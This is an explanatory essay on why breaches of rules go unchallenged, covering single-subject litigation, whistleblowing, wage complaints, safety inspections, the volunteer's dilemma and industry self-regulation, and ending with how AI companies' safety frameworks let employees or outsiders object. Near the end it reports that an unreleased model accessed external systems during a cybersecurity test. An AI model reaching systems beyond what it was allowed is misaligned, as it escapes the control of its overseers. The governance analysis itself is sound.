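Missouri sets a deadline by statute instead. Section 516.500, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Legislative bills, actions on procedural defect in enactment, time limitations, exceptions*, requires a lawsuit over a procedural defect to begin before the end of the next full regular legislative session after the law takes effect. Most Missouri laws take effect in late August and the regular session ends in May, so challengers usually have about nine months.

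The statute makes an exception if the law had not yet harmed anyone who could have sued in time. The first people harmed then have until the end of the next full legislative session after the harm. Even then, nobody can sue more than five years after the law takes effect. A state senator filed a bill in December 1999 to repeal the whole section (Missouri Senate, *An Act To repeal section 516.500, RSMo 1994, relating to court procedures*, 1999), but the section was still in force in 2025.

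Another exception to the deadline, explained in a footnote to the Missouri Supreme Court's *Schaefer v. Koster*, covers criminal defendants who raise the defect as a defence. Someone facing prison can therefore wait until the state brings charges, and doesn't have to watch new legislation and sue promptly as a business does. Missouri also gives many people standing to sue. In the Goldwater Institute's *First Amended Petition* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on their standing as taxpayers, after stating that they sued before the deadline. Broad standing makes a short deadline less harsh, because somebody can object before a law injures a particular person.

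The enrolled-bill doctrine can protect a violation from the start. An enrolled bill is the final text signed by the legislature's presiding officers. Courts that follow the doctrine treat the signatures as conclusive proof that the legislature passed the bill properly, and refuse to consider evidence to the contrary. This matters most for procedural rules, such as a minimum number of days before a vote, because a law's text doesn't show whether legislators followed them.

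A single-subject violation is different, since anyone can read the law and see what it covers. But judges often consider the process too, and are more suspicious of a provision added at the last minute. A court loses that evidence when the doctrine bars it from examining how a signed bill was passed. Evans and Bannister identify the doctrine as one of two main reasons Indiana's courts have seldom enforced the single-subject rule. The other is the almost complete deference to the legislature that those courts adopted around the time of the Civil War.

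### What a count of lawsuits leaves out

The 102 single-subject cases of 2016 show that people still use the rule, but they don't measure how often legislatures break it. Suppose one state's legislature passes ten laws a year that violate the rule, and opponents challenge them all. Another state's legislature passes 500 such laws, and opponents challenge one in fifty. Each state would have ten lawsuits. Some lawsuits also challenge laws that comply with the rule, so the number of cases could exceed the number of violations.

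The same problem affects comparisons between states. Dragich searched for challenges that had reached states' highest courts between 1990 and August 2000 under the single-subject rule and two related rules. She found 87, from 28 states. Missouri had ten, while 22 states had none. The count doesn't show whether Missouri's legislature was unusually careless or Missouri had more people willing to sue.

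North Dakota offers a rare look at single-subject violations that probably went unchallenged for years. In 2023 its legislature passed a bill that funded various state operations and also enlarged the board of the public employees' retirement system, raising the number of legislators on it from two to four. The board sued, and the state's Supreme Court struck down the entire bill. Claire Cory, a state representative, said in CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a 'single subject' rule* (2024) that similar bills had passed in earlier sessions without trouble. The 2023 bill was challenged because one provision had annoyed an organisation with the means to sue, and the challenge surprised legislators.

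The board's victory did not last long. At a special session in October 2023, the legislature passed 14 separate bills to replace the one it had lost, and one of them changed the membership of the board. Missouri's legislature likewise passed a new ban on local minimum wages, as a separate law, after the state's Supreme Court struck down the previous ban in 2017.

Replacing the lost law was harder in Illinois. Dragich recounts that after the Safe Neighborhoods Law was struck down, legislators could not at first agree on its gun provisions, even though the governor called a special session. They later compromised, and new gun provisions took effect in April 2000 in separate acts, such as Public Act 91-690. The ruling blocked such provisions only briefly, but it made legislators settle them separately, which is the purpose of the single-subject rule.

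Lax enforcement may also encourage more violations. Evans and Bannister cite a Minnesota appeals court that linked the growing need for the rule to the courts' own leniency. David Schultz, a political scientist at Hamline University, told CSG Midwest that Minnesota's rule had been "de facto dead" for a quarter of a century. It is hard to prove from this that leniency causes violations, because legislation has also become longer and more complicated for other reasons.

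To measure compliance properly, researchers would need to take a random sample of laws, including ones nobody has challenged, and have independent readers count the subjects in each.

### One lawsuit in Oklahoma

Oklahoma's Comprehensive Lawsuit Reform Act of 2009 was meant to limit many kinds of civil lawsuit. Its 90 sections dealt with class actions, expert witnesses and asbestos claims, but also with seat belts, livestock and school discipline. The House passed it by 86 votes to 13 and the Senate by 42 to 5, according to the Federalist Society's *Citing Rule Against "Log Rolling," Oklahoma Supreme Court Overturns Comprehensive State Tort* (2013).

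The challenge came from a wrongful death suit against the owner of a rehabilitation centre. The owner asked the court to dismiss the suit under section 19 of the act, which required an expert's affidavit in certain negligence cases. The dead person's estate replied that the act violated the single-subject rule. The trial court disagreed and dismissed the suit, but on June 4, 2013, the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed that decision and struck down all 90 sections. The act had a clause meant to save the remaining parts if a court rejected some of them, but the majority thought sorting through so many provisions would be "both dangerous and difficult".

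A law with overwhelming support was struck down after about four years because one estate needed to get rid of one section. It might have survived much longer if the owner had relied on a different defence. A filing deadline like Missouri's would not necessarily have prevented the disruption, because the dispute over section 19 began in 2009 and most of the delay came from the courts.

Two dissenting justices argued that the act did have one subject, tort reform. They said the majority's reasoning might also invalidate codes the legislature had already passed, including a commercial code of 368 sections and an evidence code of 78. Courts in other states have split on this question. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld a broad tort reform package as a law about "civil actions", and Ohio's struck one down.

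The governor called a special session, and the legislature passed 23 separate bills made up of provisions from the old act. This is some evidence that the original act did not bundle in proposals that lacked majority support, although not all the members who voted in 2013 had voted in 2009.

Oklahoma is also a good place to test whether enforcement deters violations, because its Supreme Court enforces the rule more strictly than most. In 2010, after finding seven violations in the previous two decades, the court wrote that it was "growing weary" of admonishing the legislature. Briffault counts at least four more by 2019. Striking down a law undoes that violation, but legislators who can pass the same provisions again have little reason to change their habits.

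### Whether judges follow the rule

An objector who sues in time still needs a judge who will apply the rule. *Does Law Matter?* (2011), by the law professor Michael Gilbert, tested whether judges do so in cases about ballot propositions. To measure the law independently of the judges, Gilbert surveyed students, who counted the subjects in each proposition, and compared their counts with the judges' votes. Going from the fewest subjects to the most was associated with a 78-percentage-point rise in the chance that a judge would find a violation.

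That is a very large effect, and it suggests that different readers understand "subject" fairly consistently. But it compares propositions at the two ends of the scale, where the answer is likely to be obvious. Two propositions near the middle would differ by much less. Gilbert also found that judges' ideology predicted their votes, especially when a proposition was politically prominent or the law was unclear.

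John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen put more weight on politics. Their 2010 study covered 765 votes by judges in single-subject cases about voter initiatives between 1997 and 2006. They used each judge's party affiliation to estimate whether the judge would like the measure. In states where courts enforced the rule aggressively, this estimate strongly predicted the vote. In *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they call the effect "huge" and report that it grew as enforcement became stricter. They think judges fall back on their preferences when no neutral principle is available, but they don't accuse the judges of deliberate bias.

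The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. If a proposition plainly covers five unrelated topics, most judges will probably say so whatever their politics. A lenient court strikes down only measures like that. A strict court also has to rule on measures that might contain one subject or two, where the judge's own views can have more influence. Stricter enforcement would therefore catch more violations but make the results less predictable. Both studies covered ballot measures, so the effects may differ in size for ordinary legislation.

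Marshfield reviews this research and concludes that courts should be much more lenient with citizen initiatives, which 24 states allow. Courts have grown stricter with them since about 2000 because, they say, voters should not face a confusing package or a forced choice. Marshfield replies that voters in competitive campaigns are good at judging whether a package would improve on current law. He thinks courts should still review initiatives strictly when they benefit private or local interests. If a general initiative covers too much, he suggests that courts could split it into separate ballot questions instead of removing it from the ballot.

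Briffault told CSG Midwest that the case for the single-subject rule is stronger for initiatives than for bills, because voters can't amend a ballot measure the way legislators can amend a bill. That is a good reason to check initiatives early, as Florida and Colorado do with mandatory reviews before the election. But early review doesn't prevent inconsistent rulings. Nebraska's Supreme Court kept a medical cannabis initiative off the ballot because it covered cultivation, use and health insurance, among other things. In 2023 a lower court in the same state upheld a law that restricted both abortion and gender-transition care, because both "relate to health care".

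### Whether a lapse does any harm

Letting violations become immune from challenge is a problem if the single-subject rule prevents something bad, which several of the scholars who have studied it most closely doubt. Gilbert (2005), in *Single Subject Rules and Public Choice Theory*, argues that logrolling is not necessarily harmful. An invented example with three legislators shows why. Each number is the gain or loss to a legislator's district.

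| Proposal | A | B | C | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails 1–2 |
| Bridge | −1 | +5 | −1 | +3 | Fails 1–2 |
| Both in one bill | +4 | +4 | −2 | +6 | Passes 2–1 |

Both projects are worth more than they cost, and neither can pass without the other. A strictly enforced single-subject rule would block them unless A and B trusted each other to trade votes across two bills. But if each project cost C's district 6 instead of 1, the package would lose 4 overall and still pass by the same vote. A judge who saw only the bill and the vote could not tell whether the package was worth more than it cost.

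Riders are more clearly harmful. Suppose that a popular bill is worth 3 to each district, and A uses a committee position to attach the library to it. B and C still gain 2 each, so they vote for the bill, but both would have preferred it without the library. Gilbert considers riders a separate and more serious threat for this reason. They are hard to identify in practice because sponsors often don't know whether their bill already has enough votes, so even they may be unsure whether an added provision was a rider or was needed to win a majority.

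Briffault adds that vote-trading can help minority groups, who rarely have enough votes to pass what matters most to them. He also doubts that stricter courts would improve legislation, given Oklahoma's experience. Most states already do roughly what he favours: they defer to the legislature and strike down only the most egregious combinations. He calls this "probably the least bad approach, but still unsatisfactory". Matsusaka and Hasen also favour deference if states keep the rule, and they know of no empirical study showing that multi-subject initiatives have harmed the public.

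This is a strong argument against spending much effort on catching every violation. If many violations are harmless compromises, leaving them unchallenged does little harm, and people can rely on the law without worrying that a court will void it years later. The argument is weaker for provisions like the one that started the Iowa case, which failed several times on its own before passing in a long bill at the end of a session. It protected a few companies from competition, which is close to the private favours that worried the 19th-century conventions.

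Losing the right to object also harms some people more than others. A trade association that misses a deadline can lobby for a new law. Someone facing decades in prison under an improperly passed statute has no comparable alternative, and may have had no reason to read the statute before the deadline passed. Missouri exempts criminal defendants from its deadline, but Florida's codification doctrine has no such exception.

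## Why people who could object stay silent

Before North Dakota's retirement board sued over a catch-all funding bill in 2023, the legislature had reportedly passed similar bills without being challenged. Nobody knows why. People may not have noticed what the bills contained, or may have liked it. A lawsuit may have seemed too expensive for what it could achieve. Or several people may have been willing to sue, but each expected someone else to do it.

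Silence looks the same under all four explanations, but they call for different remedies. Publishing a company's safety test results helps if the breach was hidden, but does little if the people who read the results gain from the breach or would lose their jobs by mentioning it. In the formula for the chance that a breach has a consequence, secrecy lowers the chance that someone sees the breach, while the other three causes lower the chance that a person with standing objects.

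### Breaches that nobody notices

Corporate fraud is hard to object to because the people committing it hide it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed them. Employees, journalists and the regulators of particular industries exposed many of the frauds, although the obvious candidates were investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices financial markets.

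In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 19% of the frauds, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. People and organisations with an explicit mandate to look for fraud exposed only 35% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards. The Act may have caused that improvement, but there was no comparison group of unaffected companies.

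Access to information explains part of the pattern. An employee may come across a false invoice at work, while an outsider has to look for one. Dyck and colleagues also found that improving one's reputation was generally a weak motive, except for journalists, and that money helped explain why employees came forward.

The study's main limit is that it covers only frauds that somebody exposed. Suppose companies committed 1,000 frauds and 200 were exposed, 38 of them (19%) by employees. If employees had also known about 500 of the others and kept quiet, the data would look the same. The study is good evidence on who objects when somebody does, but it can't show how often people who know about a fraud stay silent.

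### Breaches that suit everyone present

Suppose an engineer, a manager and a salesperson will all earn a bonus if their company launches a product on Friday, but a required safety test would take until Monday. All three know the company is skipping the test, and any of them may object under company rules, but none has a reason to. Giving a fourth colleague the right to object would not help if that colleague would earn the same bonus. The same problem arises in logrolling, where legislators trade votes for each other's projects, when the people who will pay for those projects have no vote on the deal.

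One way to recognise this situation is to ask whether people would object if doing so were safe and anonymous. A frightened employee would, but the three colleagues would still say nothing, so protecting objectors from retaliation does not help here. The right to object needs to belong to someone who loses from the breach, or someone whose pay doesn't depend on the breach. North Dakota's retirement board was in that position, and so is the Senate's minority party when it looks for Byrd rule violations.

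### When objecting costs more than it returns

In a hypothetical case, an employer has withheld $800 in overtime pay from a worker. A complaint to the government has a 50% chance of recovering the money and a 10% chance of getting the worker fired, which would cost $6,000 in lost income. The expected gain is $400 and the expected loss is $600, so the worker does better by keeping quiet, even with a good case. The complaint might also recover wages for twenty colleagues, but a worker thinking only about their own finances would ignore that.

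Enforcement of US labour law depends heavily on workers' complaints. Weil (2010), in *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement*, told the Labor Department that complaints had led to 76% of its wage and hour investigations in 2008. He wrote that workers in the worst industries are often the most reluctant to complain, because of their immigration status, because they don't know their rights, or because they fear for their jobs.

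In US workplaces, complaints often don't come from the industries with the most violations, so relying on them can miss where the law is broken most. In a 2005 article, *Why Complain?*, David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared complaint rates across industries with estimates of how often employers broke the law. They found little overlap between the industries with the most complaints and those with the most violations, according to a summary in *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement* (Galvin, Round and Fine, 2020). In a follow-up, *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, Weil and Pyles concluded that compliance explained only a fairly small part of the differences in complaint rates. They later conservatively estimated that there were about 130 overtime violations for every complaint.

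Galvin and colleagues applied the same method to San Francisco's minimum wage. They compared complaints to the city between 2005 and 2018 with violations estimated from a federal survey of workers. Some of the contrasts were extreme:

| Industry | Estimated violations per 10,000 workers | Complaints per 10,000 workers | Estimated violations per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private households | 5,098 | 4 | 1,327 |
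| Social assistance | 1,524 | 2 | 811 |
| Food services and drinking places | 2,392 | 80 | 30 |
| Repair and maintenance | 526 | 27 | 19 |

An agency that inspected only in response to complaints would send more inspectors per worker to repair shops than to private homes, even though the estimated violation rate in private homes was nearly ten times as high. Industries with many violations but few complaints tended to employ many women and immigrants.

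Complaints in San Francisco were some guide to where violations occurred, though. Four of the ten industries with the highest violation rates were also among the ten with the highest complaint rates, and six industries were among the lowest ten on both lists. The two lists matched better than the 2005 article would suggest. Some workers had also complained to state or federal agencies instead of the city, so the table understates how often workers complained.

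In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) asked retail and food service workers what violations they had experienced and what they did about them. This comes closer to showing why a particular worker kept quiet than comparing industries can. Of these workers, 38% had experienced a violation. Only 26.5% of that group complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. Weil and colleagues attribute the gap to fear of retaliation.

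They also found that the rate of complaints to the government was about eight times as high where workers had a union. A union can make complaining safer and tell workers what the law requires. But workplaces with unions differ from others in many ways, so the union may not have caused the whole difference. It's also unclear how many of the workers who went to a manager got what they wanted. If many did, the low rate of complaints to the government overstates the problem.

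People weigh what a complaint is likely to achieve as well as what they risk by making it. The Government Accountability Office's *Fair Labor Standards Act* reports that the Labor Department declined to pursue about 20% of wage complaints from 2014 to 2019. The rate varied widely by region, and the department did not systematically record its reasons. Workers who have heard of colleagues being turned away have less reason to risk complaining.

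Some evidence also favours complaints. In *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (2004), the Government Accountability Office examined inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. In fiscal years 2000 and 2001, inspectors found serious violations at 50% of the 17,478 worksites they visited because of a complaint, and at 46% of the 41,932 worksites OSHA had chosen because of high injury rates. Industries with more injuries also tended to have more complaint inspections. Workers seem to have identified danger about as well as OSHA's own targeting did.

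Complaint inspections took longer, averaging 29.7 hours compared with 18.1, partly because more of them dealt with health hazards, which inspectors have to sample and test. Half of the 52 OSHA officials the auditors interviewed had received complaints from people who wanted revenge on an employer, though they said this was infrequent. Of the 52, 34 said almost all the complaints they saw deserved a response.

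The findings on safety and on wages are compatible, because a complaint can be a good reason to inspect the workplace it came from even though the absence of complaints is a poor reason to leave a workplace alone.

### Inspections that do not wait for a complaint

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, so no worker had to notice a hazard or risk their job to bring the inspectors in.

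*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Levine testified to a House subcommittee that there was evidence the improvement lasted at least five years.

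The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs to count injuries. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so counting from the logs could make inspections appear to cause injuries.

Inspected firms were also about as likely to stay in business as the others, and the study found no loss of jobs or sales. The sales estimate was close to zero, but its margin of error ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

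The agency chose firms at random, but the researchers could not see the full list it had chosen from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the study's evidence on cause and effect as moderate, though it noted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The study covered only single-site Californian firms with at least ten employees.

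The study also didn't compare random inspections with inspections prompted by complaints, so it can't show which kind prevents more injuries per visit. But it is fairly convincing evidence that inspectors can make workplaces safer without waiting for someone to object.

### Waiting for someone else to object

Sometimes everyone affected wants someone to object, and any one of them could bear the consequences of doing so. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game in which one volunteer can secure a benefit for the whole group. It links the game to the psychological idea of diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness to an emergency is less likely to act when others are present. Diekmann (1993) gives a group facing a broken norm as one example of the dilemma.

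Suppose N people could object to a breach. If at least one does, each of the N gains b. Each person who objects loses c, which is less than b. They all decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

A person who objects always gets b − c, while a person who stays silent gets b if at least one other person objects and 0 otherwise. If each person stays silent with probability q, the other N − 1 people all stay silent with probability q^(N−1), so the average payoff from silence is b(1 − q^(N−1)).

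If objecting were worth more than silence, everyone would object, and if it were worth less, nobody would. Neither outcome is stable when everyone behaves alike: a person who knows that others will object can save the cost, and a person who knows that nobody else will object should do it. In the stable case the two choices are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

Solving for q gives the chance that any one person stays silent:

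q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

All N people must stay silent for the breach to go unchallenged, so the chance of that is q multiplied by itself N times:

P(nobody objects) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If objecting costs a quarter of what it brings each person, so that c/b = 0.25, the results are:

| Number of people who could object | Chance that a given person objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.06 |
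| 5 | 29% | 0.18 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Very large | Close to 0 | 0.25 |

A person who knew they were the only possible objector would always object, because b is greater than c. Adding a second person creates a 6% risk that nobody objects, and adding more people raises it further. The earlier calculation for the House's 435 members assumed that a member's chance of objecting doesn't depend on how many others could object. In the volunteer's dilemma, each person's chance of objecting falls as the group grows, and it falls fast enough to outweigh the larger number of possible objectors.

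People who wait for someone else to object gain nothing by it, because on average each ends up with b − c, exactly what they would have had by objecting every time. The group would do better if it picked one person to object and shared the burden. The game has N other stable outcomes roughly like this, in which one particular person always objects and the rest never do, but Diekmann (1993) points out that groups usually can't reach them without coordination. Political parties do coordinate. Senate Democrats did so over the Byrd rule in 2025, so no member had to wonder whether someone else would read the bill.

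Making it easier to object also helps a great deal. If c/b is 0.01 instead of 0.25, the chance that everyone in a very large group stays silent falls from 25% to 1%. A House member can make a point of order in a few seconds, so they gain very little by waiting for a colleague to do it.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, tested these predictions in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. As the theory predicts, people volunteered less often in larger groups. The theory also predicts that larger groups will more often end up with no volunteer at all, but they did so less often.

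Goeree and colleagues could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. They also found that individuals differed widely in how willing they were to volunteer. Both make it more likely than in the theory that someone in a large group will object. If each of 50 people independently has at least a 5% chance of objecting, whether from principle, stubbornness or a mistake, the chance that nobody objects is at most 0.95^50, or about 8%. In the theory, with c/b = 0.25, it is roughly 25%.

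*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2019) complicates the other half of the theory. In this experiment, people played the game only once, in groups of between 3 and about 100, with two costs of volunteering. The share of people who volunteered did not fall steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups.

These experiments can isolate the effect of group size because the researchers control everything else. Every participant knows that a volunteer is needed, that volunteering will work, and what they will lose by doing it. An employee deciding whether to report a manager knows none of this for certain and may be risking a career, so we can't infer much from the laboratory rates about how often employees will speak up. But the results support giving more people the right to object, particularly if some of them are unusually willing to use it.

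### When an industry polices itself

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Public trust in the chemical industry had fallen during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how weakly these codes were enforced. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company set its own targets, judged its own progress and sent the association an annual report, signed by its chief executive, that nobody outside the company had to check. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any, partly because antitrust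 law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

Companies and outsiders probably stayed silent for several reasons. Outsiders could not easily tell which companies were following the codes. All members benefited from a label that made them look equally responsible, and exposing a competitor might have damaged the label for the company that spoke up. As Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry, so each company could leave the policing to the others.

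King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway, through shame, shared values or the exchange of good ideas. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 of toxic emissions at 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Firms with worse emissions than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

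The programme may not have caused the slower improvement, since the firms that joined were different to begin with. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that allowed for lasting differences between firms, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relied on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, when membership grew only from 130 to 160. They were cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had made its members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. Their data covered only emissions, so they could have missed progress in areas such as emergency planning.

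The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the findings by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry also designed a way to discipline members that failed to comply. He cites later research which found that members were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. King had an interest in the outcome because he credits his own study with helping to bring about the reforms. Other changes in the same years could also have contributed to the improvement. Still, it came after the industry added some of the checks that the original programme had lacked.

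Companies can also promise to police themselves while a government regulator oversees them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when such promises led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities under threat may make promises just to satisfy the regulator, but regulators may also be threatening the facilities least inclined to change.

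Short and Toffel found that facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Self-policing therefore worked worst at the facilities that most needed to improve, and they concluded that it can't replace traditional enforcement. They compared facilities that had chosen to make a promise, so their results don't show what would happen if a government required every company to make one.

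The US nuclear power industry's own association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could turn to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox recount that the institute twice gave the commission its private assessment of a member, after which the commission could carry out its own inspection. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

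## Who can object under AI companies' own safety frameworks

The US nuclear industry's association could report a failing member to a regulator with the power to shut down its plant. AI companies' safety frameworks rarely provide a way to take a breach to an outside body with similar power. An employee can usually report a breach, but the report goes to colleagues or directors of the same company, and the company can rewrite the rule the employee believes it broke.

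Anthropic has given a body outside its management a formal role in checking its work. In February 2026, the company also dropped its promise to pause, which was probably the best-known commitment in any framework.

### Reporting a breach from inside

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models with two levels of dangerous capability. "High" capability models need them before release, and "Critical" capability models also need them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

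The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left such decisions to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff could anonymously tell that officer about possible noncompliance. The two companies' 2025 rules were similar in most respects:

| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
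| Who inside can object? | Any employee, through the company's procedure for raising concerns | Any employee, anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What can outsiders do? | Test models or give advice when OpenAI asks them to | Review compliance with the main procedures about once a year, when Anthropic commissions it |
| Who can amend the text? | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
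| What follows a breach? | An investigation and "appropriate" corrective action | An investigation and "appropriate" corrective action |

These rules give employees more than a pledge would, because someone has to investigate what they report. But they are weaker than a point of order in the House, which cannot vote on a challenged amendment until the chair has ruled. Neither company promised to hold back a model while it investigated a complaint. If an investigation takes a month and the release is ten days away, the company can release the model before it finds out that the employee was right.

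OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't force a decision either, because management can reject its advice. Only the board can overrule management. An employee who persuaded the directors that management had ignored a threshold might therefore succeed, but has no right to make the board vote on the matter.

Anonymity helps employees who fear losing their jobs. Anthropic also promised to protect them from retaliation and to send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. But if only five people have seen a test result, a manager may easily guess which of them reported it. And anonymity does not give employees a reason to object if they own shares that could rise in value after a successful release.

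### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third leading AI company to adopt a safety framework. Under a version from February 2025, internal councils reviewed and approved the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, 2026, added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Substack newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomed the update overall, partly for its new security measures against insiders and well-resourced outside groups. But it called the governance section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

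Google DeepMind involves outsiders and promises on its web page *Frontier safety* to do so "where required or appropriate". Unless a law requires it, the company decides when it is appropriate, and an expert it never invites has no way to insist on being involved.

Under Meta's first framework, from 2025, a leadership team decided whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta described the new framework as significantly more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Adding loss of control widens what counts as a breach, but it doesn't give anyone a new right to complain about one.

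xAI published its latest framework on June 30, 2026. xAI (2026) sorts the model behaviour it tests into three groups: how easily people can abuse a model, bad tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both harmful and legitimate uses, such as hacking. Its August 2025 framework included a route that bypassed management, because it said employees had whistleblower protection if they took an imminent threat to public safety to a government agency. That is valuable in an emergency. It would probably not cover an employee who thinks the company has skipped a test but can't show that anyone is in immediate danger.

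### Amendment as a form of waiver

When the House waives its germaneness rule for an amendment, the rule still applies to the next one. A company can lift a requirement more permanently by amending its own safety framework. Once the new text is in force, conduct that would have broken the old text is no longer a breach, so an employee has no violation to report.

OpenAI has also written a waiver into its framework. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the company may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must confirm that the competitor has done this, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

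Those are sensible conditions, and the public announcement prevents a silent waiver. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Senate Republicans exploited the same weakness in 2025, when they chose the budget baseline used to test their own bill. A competitor's safeguards are also hard to measure from outside, so OpenAI could sincerely but wrongly believe that its own are stronger.

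How much an amendment procedure protects a commitment depends on who has to agree. The Byrd rule holds fairly well because a Senate majority usually needs some of its opponents' votes to waive it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but not to get its consent, which would have been a much stronger protection. Anthropic also promised to publish each change before it took effect, but it set no minimum notice period, so it could in principle have published a change and relied on it the same day.

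There are good reasons to let companies amend their frameworks, though. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a company that never changed its first framework would now be following bad instructions. Amendments can also make a framework stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test. It was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

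A rule could let a company tighten its framework at once but require it to wait 90 days, or get an independent body's consent, before loosening it. The hard part would be deciding which changes loosen it, since a rewrite can tighten one requirement and drop another, as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did.

### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Under the 2025 version, if a model needed a set of protections called ASL-3 and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the danger was theft, delete the model. It would not train any model as capable or more so until the required security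 was in place.

None of this depended on what other companies did, except that Anthropic said in a footnote it might lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same danger point without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

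Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked, improving the rest and making its decisions more transparent. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals for its safety work, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose. It said the old approach had fallen short because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company could probably not meet the strictest security requirements without outside help.

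Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended a change to the company's safety policy by telling Time that stopping training models would not have helped anyone. He saw little sense in one company binding itself while its competitors raced ahead. Kaplan had become Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so he was also the person to whom staff were supposed to report breaches of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He had pushed for the change for about a year because he thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. But he accepted that people had easily come to believe that Anthropic had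 bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

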